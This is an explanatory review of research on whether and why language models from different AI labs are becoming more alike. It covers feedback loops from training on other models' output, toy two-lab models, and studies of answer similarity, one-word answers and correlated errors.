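# Which causes of similarity between AI labs' models compound across generations

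## What does it mean for a cause of similarity to compound?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The organisations that build the leading models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, are called labs. Although they compete for many of the same customers, their models often give similar answers to the same question. Researchers have proposed several causes. Labs collect much of the same human writing from the web, which now also contains text that earlier models produced. Some labs train on the output of a rival's model. Labs also tune their models towards answers that raters prefer, and they measure progress on the same public tests.

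A cause of similarity compounds if it removes a fraction of the remaining difference between labs' models in every generation, so that little difference is eventually left. A generation is one round in which labs release models, collect new data and train successors. A cause that brings models closer together only once does not compound, however strong its effect is today. We can't tell from a single measurement of similarity whether a cause compounds, because a one-off effect can produce the same figure on a given date.

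### How a model is made

Training starts from a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the lab then trains the model on example prompts and answers. Preference tuning follows, and pushes the model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. In the standard procedure, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and the lab trains a second model to predict the rankings. The lab then adjusts the language model to write answers that the second model predicts will rank highly, usually with a penalty that keeps the language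 model close to an earlier version of itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes the same order, with a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end. Labs evaluate the model on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and release it.

Another lab's output can enter a model's training at nearly every stage, and in pretraining the amount can be large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six open models, reports that about 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of the pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. Much of that text came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and it included habits as well as content. GPT-OSS-120B ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!", and the team had to strip the phrase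 out. A habitual way of framing a problem is much harder to filter than a fixed phrase.

That was a deliberate choice of data. A lab that only crawls the web can take in text from rivals' models without choosing to, because users post it online.

In SFT, the example answers may come from a rival's model (distillation). *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites Orca, whose developers fine-tuned it on large numbers of responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4. In preference tuning, a judge model can replace the human raters, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such feedback may inherit the judge's biases. Evaluation influences what the lab does next, though it normally brings in no outside text. The K2 Team, for example, chose its mix of pretraining data by predicted benchmark scores and used evaluation findings to guide later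 data and training.

What a lab carries over from its own previous model also matters. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi families in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* and found that developers reuse data from earlier generations and add newly scraped text. They also report that developers generally start an update from the previous model's weights. There is little evidence for recent models, because descriptions published after 2023 no longer list the training data in detail.

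### Shared causes, loops and attractors

A shared cause is an influence common to all labs that does not depend on what earlier models produced. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is an example to the extent that humans wrote the pages. Vu and colleagues list GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi among the models trained on parts of it. A shared cause can make models very alike, and more alike over time if labs adopt more of the same sources, but not through feedback.

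When earlier models' outputs affect later training, they create a loop that can change the gap, which is the measured difference in behaviour between models from different labs. The loop is bounded if the gap settles at a stable level, and compounding if each generation shrinks the gap further. A loop is self-reinforcing if its pull towards similarity grows stronger as models become more alike or as their output spreads. A compounding loop may or may not be self-reinforcing, because the gap can keep shrinking without the pull growing stronger.

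An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. Wei and colleagues use the weaker idea of a fixed point, a state that another round of training leaves unchanged. A ball balanced on a hilltop is at a fixed point but not at an attractor, because after a small push it rolls away and doesn't return.

### Two labs and one pool

In this invented example, two labs each have one model, and we measure only how many of each model's answers in a hundred end with a question to the user. Lab A's model starts at 30 and Lab B's at 70, so the gap is 40 points. Both models' output goes into a common pool, whose average is 50. Each lab takes a share *a* of its next training material from the pool, and the trained model reproduces the average of its material exactly.

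**Case 1: the rest of the training always uses the lab's original data.** The rule for each lab is

new behaviour = (1 − *a*) × original behaviour + *a* × pool average.

The pool contributes the same amount to both labs, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and the new gap is (1 − *a*) times the original. With *a* = 0.2, the labs move to 34 and 66, and the gap falls to 32 points, or 80% of its original size. In the next generation, the pool average is still 50 and the original data haven't changed, so the labs land on 34 and 66 again, and the gap stays at 80% however many generations follow.

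The formula of Wei and colleagues for the fixed point of a network of models reduces to this result for two equal labs that draw evenly on each other's output, provided that each model matches its training mixture exactly. They weight synthetic data by λ relative to real data, so *a* equals λ/(1 + λ). They measure diversity as a variance, so a gap at 80% corresponds to diversity at 64%, and studies that use different units need converting before they are compared. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat general patterns of who trains on whose output.

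**In case 2, each lab builds on its previous model instead.** The rule now uses "current behaviour" in place of "original behaviour". The pool still cancels, but the factor (1 − *a*) now multiplies the current gap each generation. With *a* = 0.2, the labs go to 34 and 66, then about 37 and 63, then about 40 and 60. After ten generations they are at roughly 48 and 52.

**In case 3, labs keep their original data, but the share from the pool rises.** If *a* goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, the gap falls to 90%, 80% and then 70% of its original size, and it stops falling when *a* stops rising.

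| Gap, as % of its starting size | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (original data, *a* = 0.2) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Case 2 (previous model, *a* = 0.2) | 80 | 64 | 51 | 11 |
| Case 3 (original data, *a* rising to 0.3) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

Research on how groups form opinions contains the same contrast. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people repeatedly average the opinions around them but always give some weight to their own initial opinion. If two people give both of their current opinions equal weight in the average, they end the discussion closer together but keep a fixed fraction of their disagreement, as in Case 1. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed et al., 2026) studies chains of such discussions, in which everyone starts each discussion with the opinion they held at the end of the last. If the weights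 stay the same, each discussion removes the same fraction of the remaining disagreement, as in Case 2.

So feedback alone does not imply compounding. Cases 1 and 2 have the same pool and the same *a*, and differ only in what a lab inherits. This difference also determines whether the change is reversible. A lab that stopped using the pool would return to its old behaviour in Case 1, but keep what it had absorbed in Case 2.

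Real labs probably sit between the two cases, because they reuse old data and also build on old models. Suppose that a lab takes 20% of its training influence from the pool, 10% from its original data and 70% from its previous model. The gap then falls to 80%, 66% and 56% of its starting size over three generations, which looks a lot like Case 2, but it eventually levels off at a third. Any fixed share of original data, however small, makes this loop bounded. Whether the bound is high enough to matter depends on how large that share is relative to *a*.

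Case 3 is self-reinforcing only if the loop itself raises *a*, for instance because each generation leaves more text on the web for the next one to absorb. If *a* rises because labs run short of human writing, the pull strengthens for a reason outside the loop. The trend in the gap does little to distinguish these explanations. A compounding loop with a constant *a* of 0.11 gives 89%, 79% and 70% over three generations, almost the same series as Case 3. Identifying the loop would require knowing how the labs train their models.

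### The gap and the consensus

In all three cases the average of the two labs stays at 50, but only because of how the example is set up. The consensus, meaning the average or most common behaviour across labs, can move whether or not the gap closes.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, observed this in an experiment with eight small open models. In each generation, all eight wrote texts for a common pool, and the researchers then retrained each model from its original base weights on that pool. When the models contributed equal shares, they changed together. After five generations they had moved an average of 83 units from where they began, while the average distance between them never exceeded 11.2. The units are thousandths of cosine distance, which measures how far apart two texts are after an encoder converts them to lists of numbers.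 Common function words such as "the" and "of" also fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words.

Whether the models had also become more alike depends on the encoder. With the encoder Liu and Han mainly used, the distance between models stayed roughly flat, but with another, built to capture similarity of meaning, it fell from 101 to 21. Both encoders show the models moving in nearly the same direction, so the evidence that the consensus moved is stronger than the evidence that the models converged. However, the models were small, and the equal-share pool contained no human text after the start, a more extreme training mix than any lab is known to use.

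The reverse can also happen, where the gap closes completely but the group could have reached consensus at a different value. Wang and colleagues give an example with five people, one starting at 1 and the others at 0. In a plain chain of discussions, they all end at 1/5, the average. If a vote follows each discussion, and anyone far from the result refuses to compromise in the next discussion, they all end at 5/7.

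The two cases also differ in what the attractor is. Suppose a temporary cause raises Lab A's model by 10 points in one generation. In Case 1, the jump raises the pool average by 5 points. With *a* = 0.2, both labs are then 1 point too high in the next generation and 0.2 points too high in the one after, and they soon return to 34 and 66. That pair of values is an attractor. In Case 2, the labs converge again, but on a midpoint 5 points higher than before, and they stay there. The system returns to agreement, but the agreement can be at any value, so a loop of this type could carry an accident in one generation into all the later ones.

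### What the example leaves out

Behaviour has many dimensions, and most of them are lost in a single number. Two models could converge in tone while diverging in coding style or political answers, and an average over everything would show little change. Liu and Han's two encoders are a mild example of this problem.

The cases also omit chance differences between training runs, which would keep reopening the gap in Case 2. If chance moves each model by about 2 points per generation, independently of the other, the typical gap levels off near 5 points instead of going to zero, so a compounding loop need not end in identical models.

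The example also assumes that the labs don't try to make their models distinctive, though real labs may want to. If each lab in Case 2 pushes its model 2 points away from its rival's in every generation, the gap settles at 20 points, half its initial size, because at that distance the push exactly offsets the narrowing caused by the pool. Without the pool, the same effort would widen the gap by 4 points every generation.

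## Are models from different labs becoming more alike with each generation?

Models from different labs are probably becoming more alike in the overall meaning of their answers, although the change since 2023 is small on ordinary requests. The small open models for which we have data became less alike in wording and some habits of presentation between 2024 and 2026. On one-word answers, several labs' models moved towards the common answers, while some newer Anthropic models moved away from them. The studies measure different features of the text, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The studies don't establish what caused the changes.

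### How alike the models are now

The best-known measurement is from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models each answer every request 50 times. They then compared the answers' embeddings, which are numerical encodings of the text, by cosine similarity. Texts with the same embedding score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

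Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from competing labs. Some of their answers also shared whole phrases. For example, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases.

The averages are hard to interpret without knowing what two models would score if they had little in common except the request. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a rough length, which all raise their similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for answers to the same request that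 express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another to a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original study's models and separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text.

With clustering, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them passed 0.8, the original study's threshold for strong similarity. With labels, the median was 0.70 and 20% passed. The bottom of the range for pairs of models, 0.71, is therefore about what different ideas would produce. Some effect remains, because 61% of same-request pairs in one of the original tests passed 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different labs' models resemble one another.

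Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original study's main example. Jiang and colleagues described the models' metaphors for time as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. In the 43-model data, 90% of answers used the river and 3% used weaving. The answers still concentrate heavily on one idea, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers for comparison.

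*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity of models' answers with that of people's. The study sampled answers from 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to 390 prompts in 13 languages. At least three volunteers had answered most of the prompts. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. Length may explain some of the difference, because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers and the study checked the effect of length only on repetition within a model.

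The gap between models and people also appears without embeddings. For *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty labs for one-word answers in 96 categories, putting each question to each model eight times. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In an older survey of American students, 31% named oak first. Across the 20 categories in both studies, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The tasks differed slightly, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. But the comparison counts exact words, so the difference cannot come from how an encoder represents text.

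### Distance between providers since 2023

All these results describe models at one date. To measure a trend, Patel, Crossman and colleagues collected answers from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026 (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026). They used the 100 requests from the Hivemind study and a ten-object version of the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test of creativity that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects.

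Patel and colleagues sorted the 27 months in which the models came out into nine consecutive periods of three release months each. Within each period, they measured the cosine distance between answers to the same prompt from different providers' models, then fitted a straight line to the distances across the periods. Because some providers released many more models than others, they repeated the fit 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period.

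The average distance on the Alternate Uses Task fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. The average distance on the 100 requests fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and most of the visible decline occurred from 2025 onwards. All 1,000 fits sloped downwards on both sets of prompts.

The repeated fits show that the decline does not depend on which model represents each provider, but they don't hold the set of providers constant. If newer providers released models close to the existing ones, the average distance would fall without any established lab changing. The nine periods also cover unequal lengths of time, and the early ones contain few models, so a handful of old models have a large influence on the slope.

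A more basic difficulty is that each model answered each prompt only once. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and this variation adds to the distance between two models. For embeddings of equal length, the relation is exact:

average distance between A's and B's answers = separation of their average answers + mean of A's and B's distances from themselves.

The separation is half the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings, and a model's distance from itself is the average cosine distance between two of its own answers. In Davey and colleagues' data, answers from different models are 0.250 apart on average and answers from the same model are 0.143 apart, so by this formula, variation within models accounts for 57% of the distance between them.

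Measured distance can therefore drop because the models' typical answers moved closer together, or because each model began to repeat itself more while its typical answers stayed the same. With one answer per prompt, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the decline that Patel and colleagues found.

### Meaning, wording and form

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled enough answers to separate the two. They studied fifteen open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release per family in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Every model gave at least 30 usable answers to each of 279 prompts. The researchers compared the answers on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

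Distances within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models do repeat themselves more. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14. The largest changes went in both directions:

| Feature of the answer | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (one embedding for the whole answer) | −10.0% |
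| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Words shared in the same order | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrase | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrase | +169.0% |

The first row shows a decline, as Patel and colleagues also found, although the two teams used different encoders and largely different models. The second row shows the opposite trend, even though both rows measure meaning with the same encoder.

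An example from Qiu and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. When two models explained what a linear graph is in mathematics, one gave a long answer with headings, properties and applications, and the other gave a short answer with a different and incorrect definition. The embeddings had a similarity of 0.852 because both answers covered the same topic with a similar kind of explanation. Human raters scored the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. An embedding of a whole answer combines all its content into one list of numbers, so differences between individual claims can disappear. Matching the answers sentence by sentence recovers some of these differences. Measures of shared words fall when two answers make the same point in different words, and measures of layout don't capture the point at all.

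Labs' models could therefore converge on the same advice while phrasing and ending it differently. Which measure of similarity matters depends on the concern. Closing phrases, for example, might be the first thing to check when identifying a model by its writing habits, but they should get little weight if the worry is that every assistant recommends the same plan.

In a test with 90 pairs of answers, sentence-by-sentence matching correlated more closely with human ratings of meaning (0.61) than whole-answer embeddings did (0.42). This favours the second row of the table over the first as a measure of meaning, though not by much, because the raters agreed only weakly with one another. Changes in answer length may also have contributed to the rise in the second row. If one model's answers grow longer than another's, some of the extra sentences will have no counterpart, and the score will fall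 even if the shared part of the answers hasn't changed.

The count of 14 out of 21 doesn't settle whether models are diverging, because several measures overlap and a measure of punctuation counts as much as a measure of meaning. A single lab's decision can also shift the figures for stock phrases. Each of the five families belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so if one lab's models stopped ending their answers with an offer of further help, 40% of the pairs could change at once. The significance tests cover only variation between prompts for these fifteen models, so we can't use them to tell whether other labs' models would show the same changes. Qiu and colleagues left large commercial models out of the comparison over time.

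### One-word answers within each lab

One-word answers remove most of these complications, since they have no layout, length or phrasing to compare. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how rare the answer is among all the other models' answers:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match).

An answer has a surprisal of 1 bit if half of the other models gave the same answer, and 2 bits if a quarter did. Each further bit halves the share. A small adjustment keeps the surprisal finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's score is its average surprisal over all its answers, so a low score means it usually gives the common answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30.

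Parikh followed 58 models through successive releases from six providers, comparing each model with earlier ones from the same lab so that new providers entering the sample would not distort the trend. Surprisal fell with release order, with a correlation of −0.27. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. However, the release order mixes large flagship models with small, cheap ones. When Parikh compared releases only within the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero because chance would produce one at least this strong 42% of the time.

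The average hides clear differences between labs. Within tiers, four of the six lineages still conform more over time. The correlation between score and release order is −0.47 for GPT, −0.60 for xAI's Grok, −0.70 for Qwen's flagships and −0.89 for the Flash models in Google's Gemini family. In the GPT lineage, the score fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Scores for Anthropic's Claude models also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. Some later releases moved away from the common answers, with Fable 5 at 1.76, Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. But Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored between 1.19 and 1.35, close to the lowest in the census, so the reversal does not cover the whole generation. Scores can also change considerably between consecutive releases under the same name, as they did from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

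Without Claude, the within-tier correlation for the other five lineages is −0.40, which would rarely occur by chance. Parikh excluded Claude after seeing the results and treats the analysis as exploratory. The −0.40 figure doesn't establish a general trend, because a lab that moves away from the others is evidence against one.

DeepSeek's models show no steady trend. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, V3.2 scored 3.23, and the two V4 models scored between 1.8 and 1.9. Much of V3.2's increase came from variation between attempts. When Parikh requested the least random setting, V3.2 fell to 2.03 bits, against 1.48 for V3-0324. The score therefore mixes a model's typical answer with its variation between attempts, as the embedding studies do. Such variation doesn't explain the result for Fable 5, which gave "gouda" as a cheese and "mango" as a fruit in all eight attempts.

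Models that stop giving the common answer don't always become less alike. GPT-5.6 Terra also answered "mango" every time. Across the census, mango made up 77% of the fruit answers that weren't "apple", and in most categories with a strong favourite, the models that avoided it tended to choose the same second answer. Two labs' models could therefore both get higher surprisal scores and still give identical answers.

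Part of the trend may also come from how providers run the models. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Their average score was 1.54 bits under the providers' default settings and 2.10 with reasoning switched off. If newer models reason by default more often than older ones, they will give more conventional answers in the census, regardless of any changes in their training data.

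### Agreement with other models and with readers

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used a task without generated prose. They collected 120 web pages on which ordinary readers had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences on each page by importance. They kept each model's top fifth and measured how much two selections overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would predict.

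Two readers had an excess overlap of 0.040, or about half a sentence on a typical page, where each selection has 14 sentences. The excess overlap was 0.056 for two models released in 2024 and 0.178 for two released in 2026. Agreement between models roughly tripled, but so did agreement between models and readers, which rose from 0.013 to 0.037.

The comparison between years is weak evidence on its own. The 2024 group had four open-weight models and one closed model, none at the frontier, while the 2026 group had five closed models and one open-weight model. Closed frontier models generally agree more, so size and access could explain much of the rise. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe later tested four newer OpenAI models, agreement did not increase with release date, though those releases spanned only a few months. Self-consistency also affects the comparison. GPT-4o's agreement with its own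 second attempt was only 0.101, while GPT-5.4's was 0.272. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 was 0.203, about twice GPT-4o's agreement with itself.

Agreement with readers also rose, so newer models may simply have become better at finding the sentences that people consider important, which would make them agree more with each other. Nakayashiki and Watanabe point out that models now agree with each other far more than with readers, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because individual readers differ so much. The combined choices of six readers agreed with another reader's choices at only about 0.056. Two models that predicted the average reader perfectly would agree with each other completely but only weakly with any one reader. Some of the convergence could therefore be towards human judgement, which is a shared cause.

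### Why a falling gap does not identify a loop

Suppose we set aside the doubts about sampling and accept the larger of the two declines that Patel and colleagues found, on the Alternate Uses Task. The distance fell from about 0.50 to about 0.39 in eight steps, as it would if a compounding loop removed 3% of the remaining distance at each step. A steady increase in the human data that labs share could instead produce a straight-line decline between the same two values, and over those steps the two paths would never be more than about 0.004 apart. They would separate clearly only much later. After 30 steps, the distance would be 0.20 with the compounding loop and 0.09 with the straight-line decline.

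A bounded loop also fits. Case 3 of the two-lab example would produce the same fall if the share of training material from the common pool rose from zero to about 22%. We cannot tell from the measured distances which of these processes caused the fall, and they have very different consequences for later generations.

The pattern across features is slightly more informative. In the two-lab example, a lab that draws on the pool takes in everything about its text, so the pool shrinks every difference by the same proportion. Qiu and colleagues instead found that models became much more alike in their use of lists and much less alike in how they end an answer. A common pool therefore cannot be the only influence on these features. It could still be one of several. For example, each lab's own fine-tuning could be pushing the closing phrases apart faster than the pool pulls them together.

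A flat or widening gap between models therefore does not prove that feedback is absent. A lab's efforts to keep its model distinctive may be offsetting a pull toward similarity, which could become measurable if those efforts stopped.

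## How much similarity would arise without any feedback?

Models from different labs would probably be quite similar even if no lab had ever trained on another model's output. Labs train their models on much of the same human writing, and many questions have a right answer that any good model will find. These causes can also increase similarity over time, as models improve or labs' sources overlap more. The evidence is too indirect to say how much of today's similarity they explain. It is weakest for open-ended answers, because the most direct experiments used models that may already have been trained on AI-written text.

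### Shared writing and a shared objective

In pretraining, a model does best when the probability it gives each next word matches how often that word follows in the training text. Two labs with identical data and perfect training would therefore get the same base model, even without any contact.

Sharing some training data would make the models somewhat alike even without feedback. Suppose neither lab in the two-lab example uses any model output. Each takes half of its human text from a common archive with an average of 50, and the other half from its own sources, which average 30 for Lab A and 70 for Lab B. The models then average 40 and 60, so the gap is 20 points instead of 40, and it stays at 20 in every generation. If the common share rises to 60% and then 70%, the gap falls to 16 and then 12, but it stops falling when the share stops rising. The real overlap between labs' human text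 is hard to estimate without detailed lists of their data.

Shared data alone would not make models as uniform as they are. In Parikh's census, models asked to name a tree said "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of students. Two models that reproduced the students' answers would both say "oak" in only about 10% of attempts. If each lab's later training pushed its model towards the model's most likely answer, until it said "oak" 95% of the time, both would say "oak" in about 90% of attempts, even though neither lab had used the other's output. A mild preference in human writing can therefore become near-unanimous if every lab separately exaggerates it. This process ends once each model always gives its most likely answer.

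### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Models trained on different data might still become similar because the data describe the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and text both record the same world, so networks that model either of them well should come to represent it in similar ways.

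The hypothesis is about representations, the lists of numbers that a network converts its inputs into. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models by finding each picture's nearest neighbours in every model's representation and counting how many neighbours each pair of models shared. Models that performed well across many tasks shared more neighbours with each other than models that performed poorly. The researchers then compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures. Some of these image models were trained on pictures alone, so they can't have learned the shared structure from chatbot text.

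Huh and colleagues expect the convergence to continue as models grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one. Neither argument requires feedback between models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the measured convergence may be an artefact. On some measures, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. Networks with more layers also offer more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score of the best-matching pair. The researchers estimated these chance scores by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures. After they corrected for chance, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items largely lost their upward trend.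 Models still had similar neighbours for each item, but not similar distances between those neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between relations and distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a trend if researchers apply it to the best match across all layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question. They also examined an earlier finding that agreement on neighbours collapses on larger test sets. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 pictures but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, which is a much finer test. In their experiments, agreement stayed roughly stable when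 the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set.

Researchers agree less on what the convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming but asks what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests more modestly that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. This is enough to explain similarity between labs' models, because two models could both converge on the statistics of the web, including its errors.

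But similar representations don't guarantee similar answers. Two models could both place "river" and "thief" close to "time" and still prefer different metaphors. The hypothesis therefore explains models' shared knowledge better than their shared choices.

### Why better models agree more often

On questions with a right answer, we should expect agreement to rise as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models that make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 25% of questions if each is right half the time, and on 81% if each is right 90% of the time.

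Independent progress toward correct answers can look just like a compounding loop. Suppose two labs work independently, and each halves its model's error rate every generation, from 20% to 10% to 5%. At least one of the models is then wrong on 36% of questions, then 19%, then about 10%. The models can only disagree on those questions, so the share on which they could disagree roughly halves each generation. Such progress may explain some of the measured decline in distance between labs' models, at least for requests with factual content. It can't explain agreement on "oak", because other trees, such as maple, would be equally correct answers.

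### Agreement on mistakes

Models can agree because they are both right, so researchers look at whether they choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

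More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm regression, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both are average. Sharing a developer adds only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared developer (7) or a shared architecture (8).

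Some of this similarity could come from the questions. Accurate models get the easy ones right, so their errors may fall mostly on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as sharing an error.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

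similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The score compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracies, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which suggests difficulty was not the main cause. But the expected agreement assumes wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option still raises the score.

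Tempting wrong options can make models' errors much more similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match by chance. Shared failure remained above chance, at about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. However, their measure rises both when models fail on the same questions and when they choose the same wrong answers, so questions that are hard for every model may account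 for part of the excess.

Tieman and Markou found that models whose open-ended answers were more similar as raw text tended to share more failures, but similarity of meaning did not predict shared failure. They measured text similarity by how much a compression program gains from handling two answers together, corrected for how often each character occurs. Average shared failure fell from 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar text to 0.086 for the least similar. It was about 0.14 both for the pairs closest in meaning and for the pairs furthest apart. After the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the link between text similarity and shared failure had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, though it was statistically clear on only four. They did not establish what causes the link.

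Models from different labs can share mistakes without any feedback, because every lab that trains on the web can pick up the same popular misconceptions from human writing. Training after pretraining probably contributes to the similarity too, since Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in instruction-tuned models (those given SFT on instructions and answers).

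Some pairs of models are also suspiciously close. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which probably builds on the other, matched on 97%. Training on the same text seems unlikely to make two models match more closely than that, so a shared component or copied output more plausibly explains the match between the Google and Writer models.

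### Preferred metaphors in base models

Open-ended requests have no right answer, so correctness can't explain why models share preferences. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to find the stage of training at which these preferences appear. They took four open models and sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 requests from the Hivemind study. After SFT, answers from the same model already had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.81. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning together added 0.03 to 0.10.

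SFT could have created this uniformity or merely exposed it. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y" and 950 general examples that included no requests for metaphors. The 30 metaphors excluded the five test subjects (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any images that might influence the answers, so the model could learn the format but not the answers. The researchers then asked it for 100 metaphors on each subject. The most common image was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a subject appeared in 39% of answers.

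Next, they repeated the training with one additional metaphor for each subject:

- An example with the model's favourite image raised that image to between 48% and 92% of answers.
- An example with its sixth most common image left that image at between 1% and 12%.
- An example with an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, had no lasting effect. The model did not adopt the image, and the old favourites usually remained on top.

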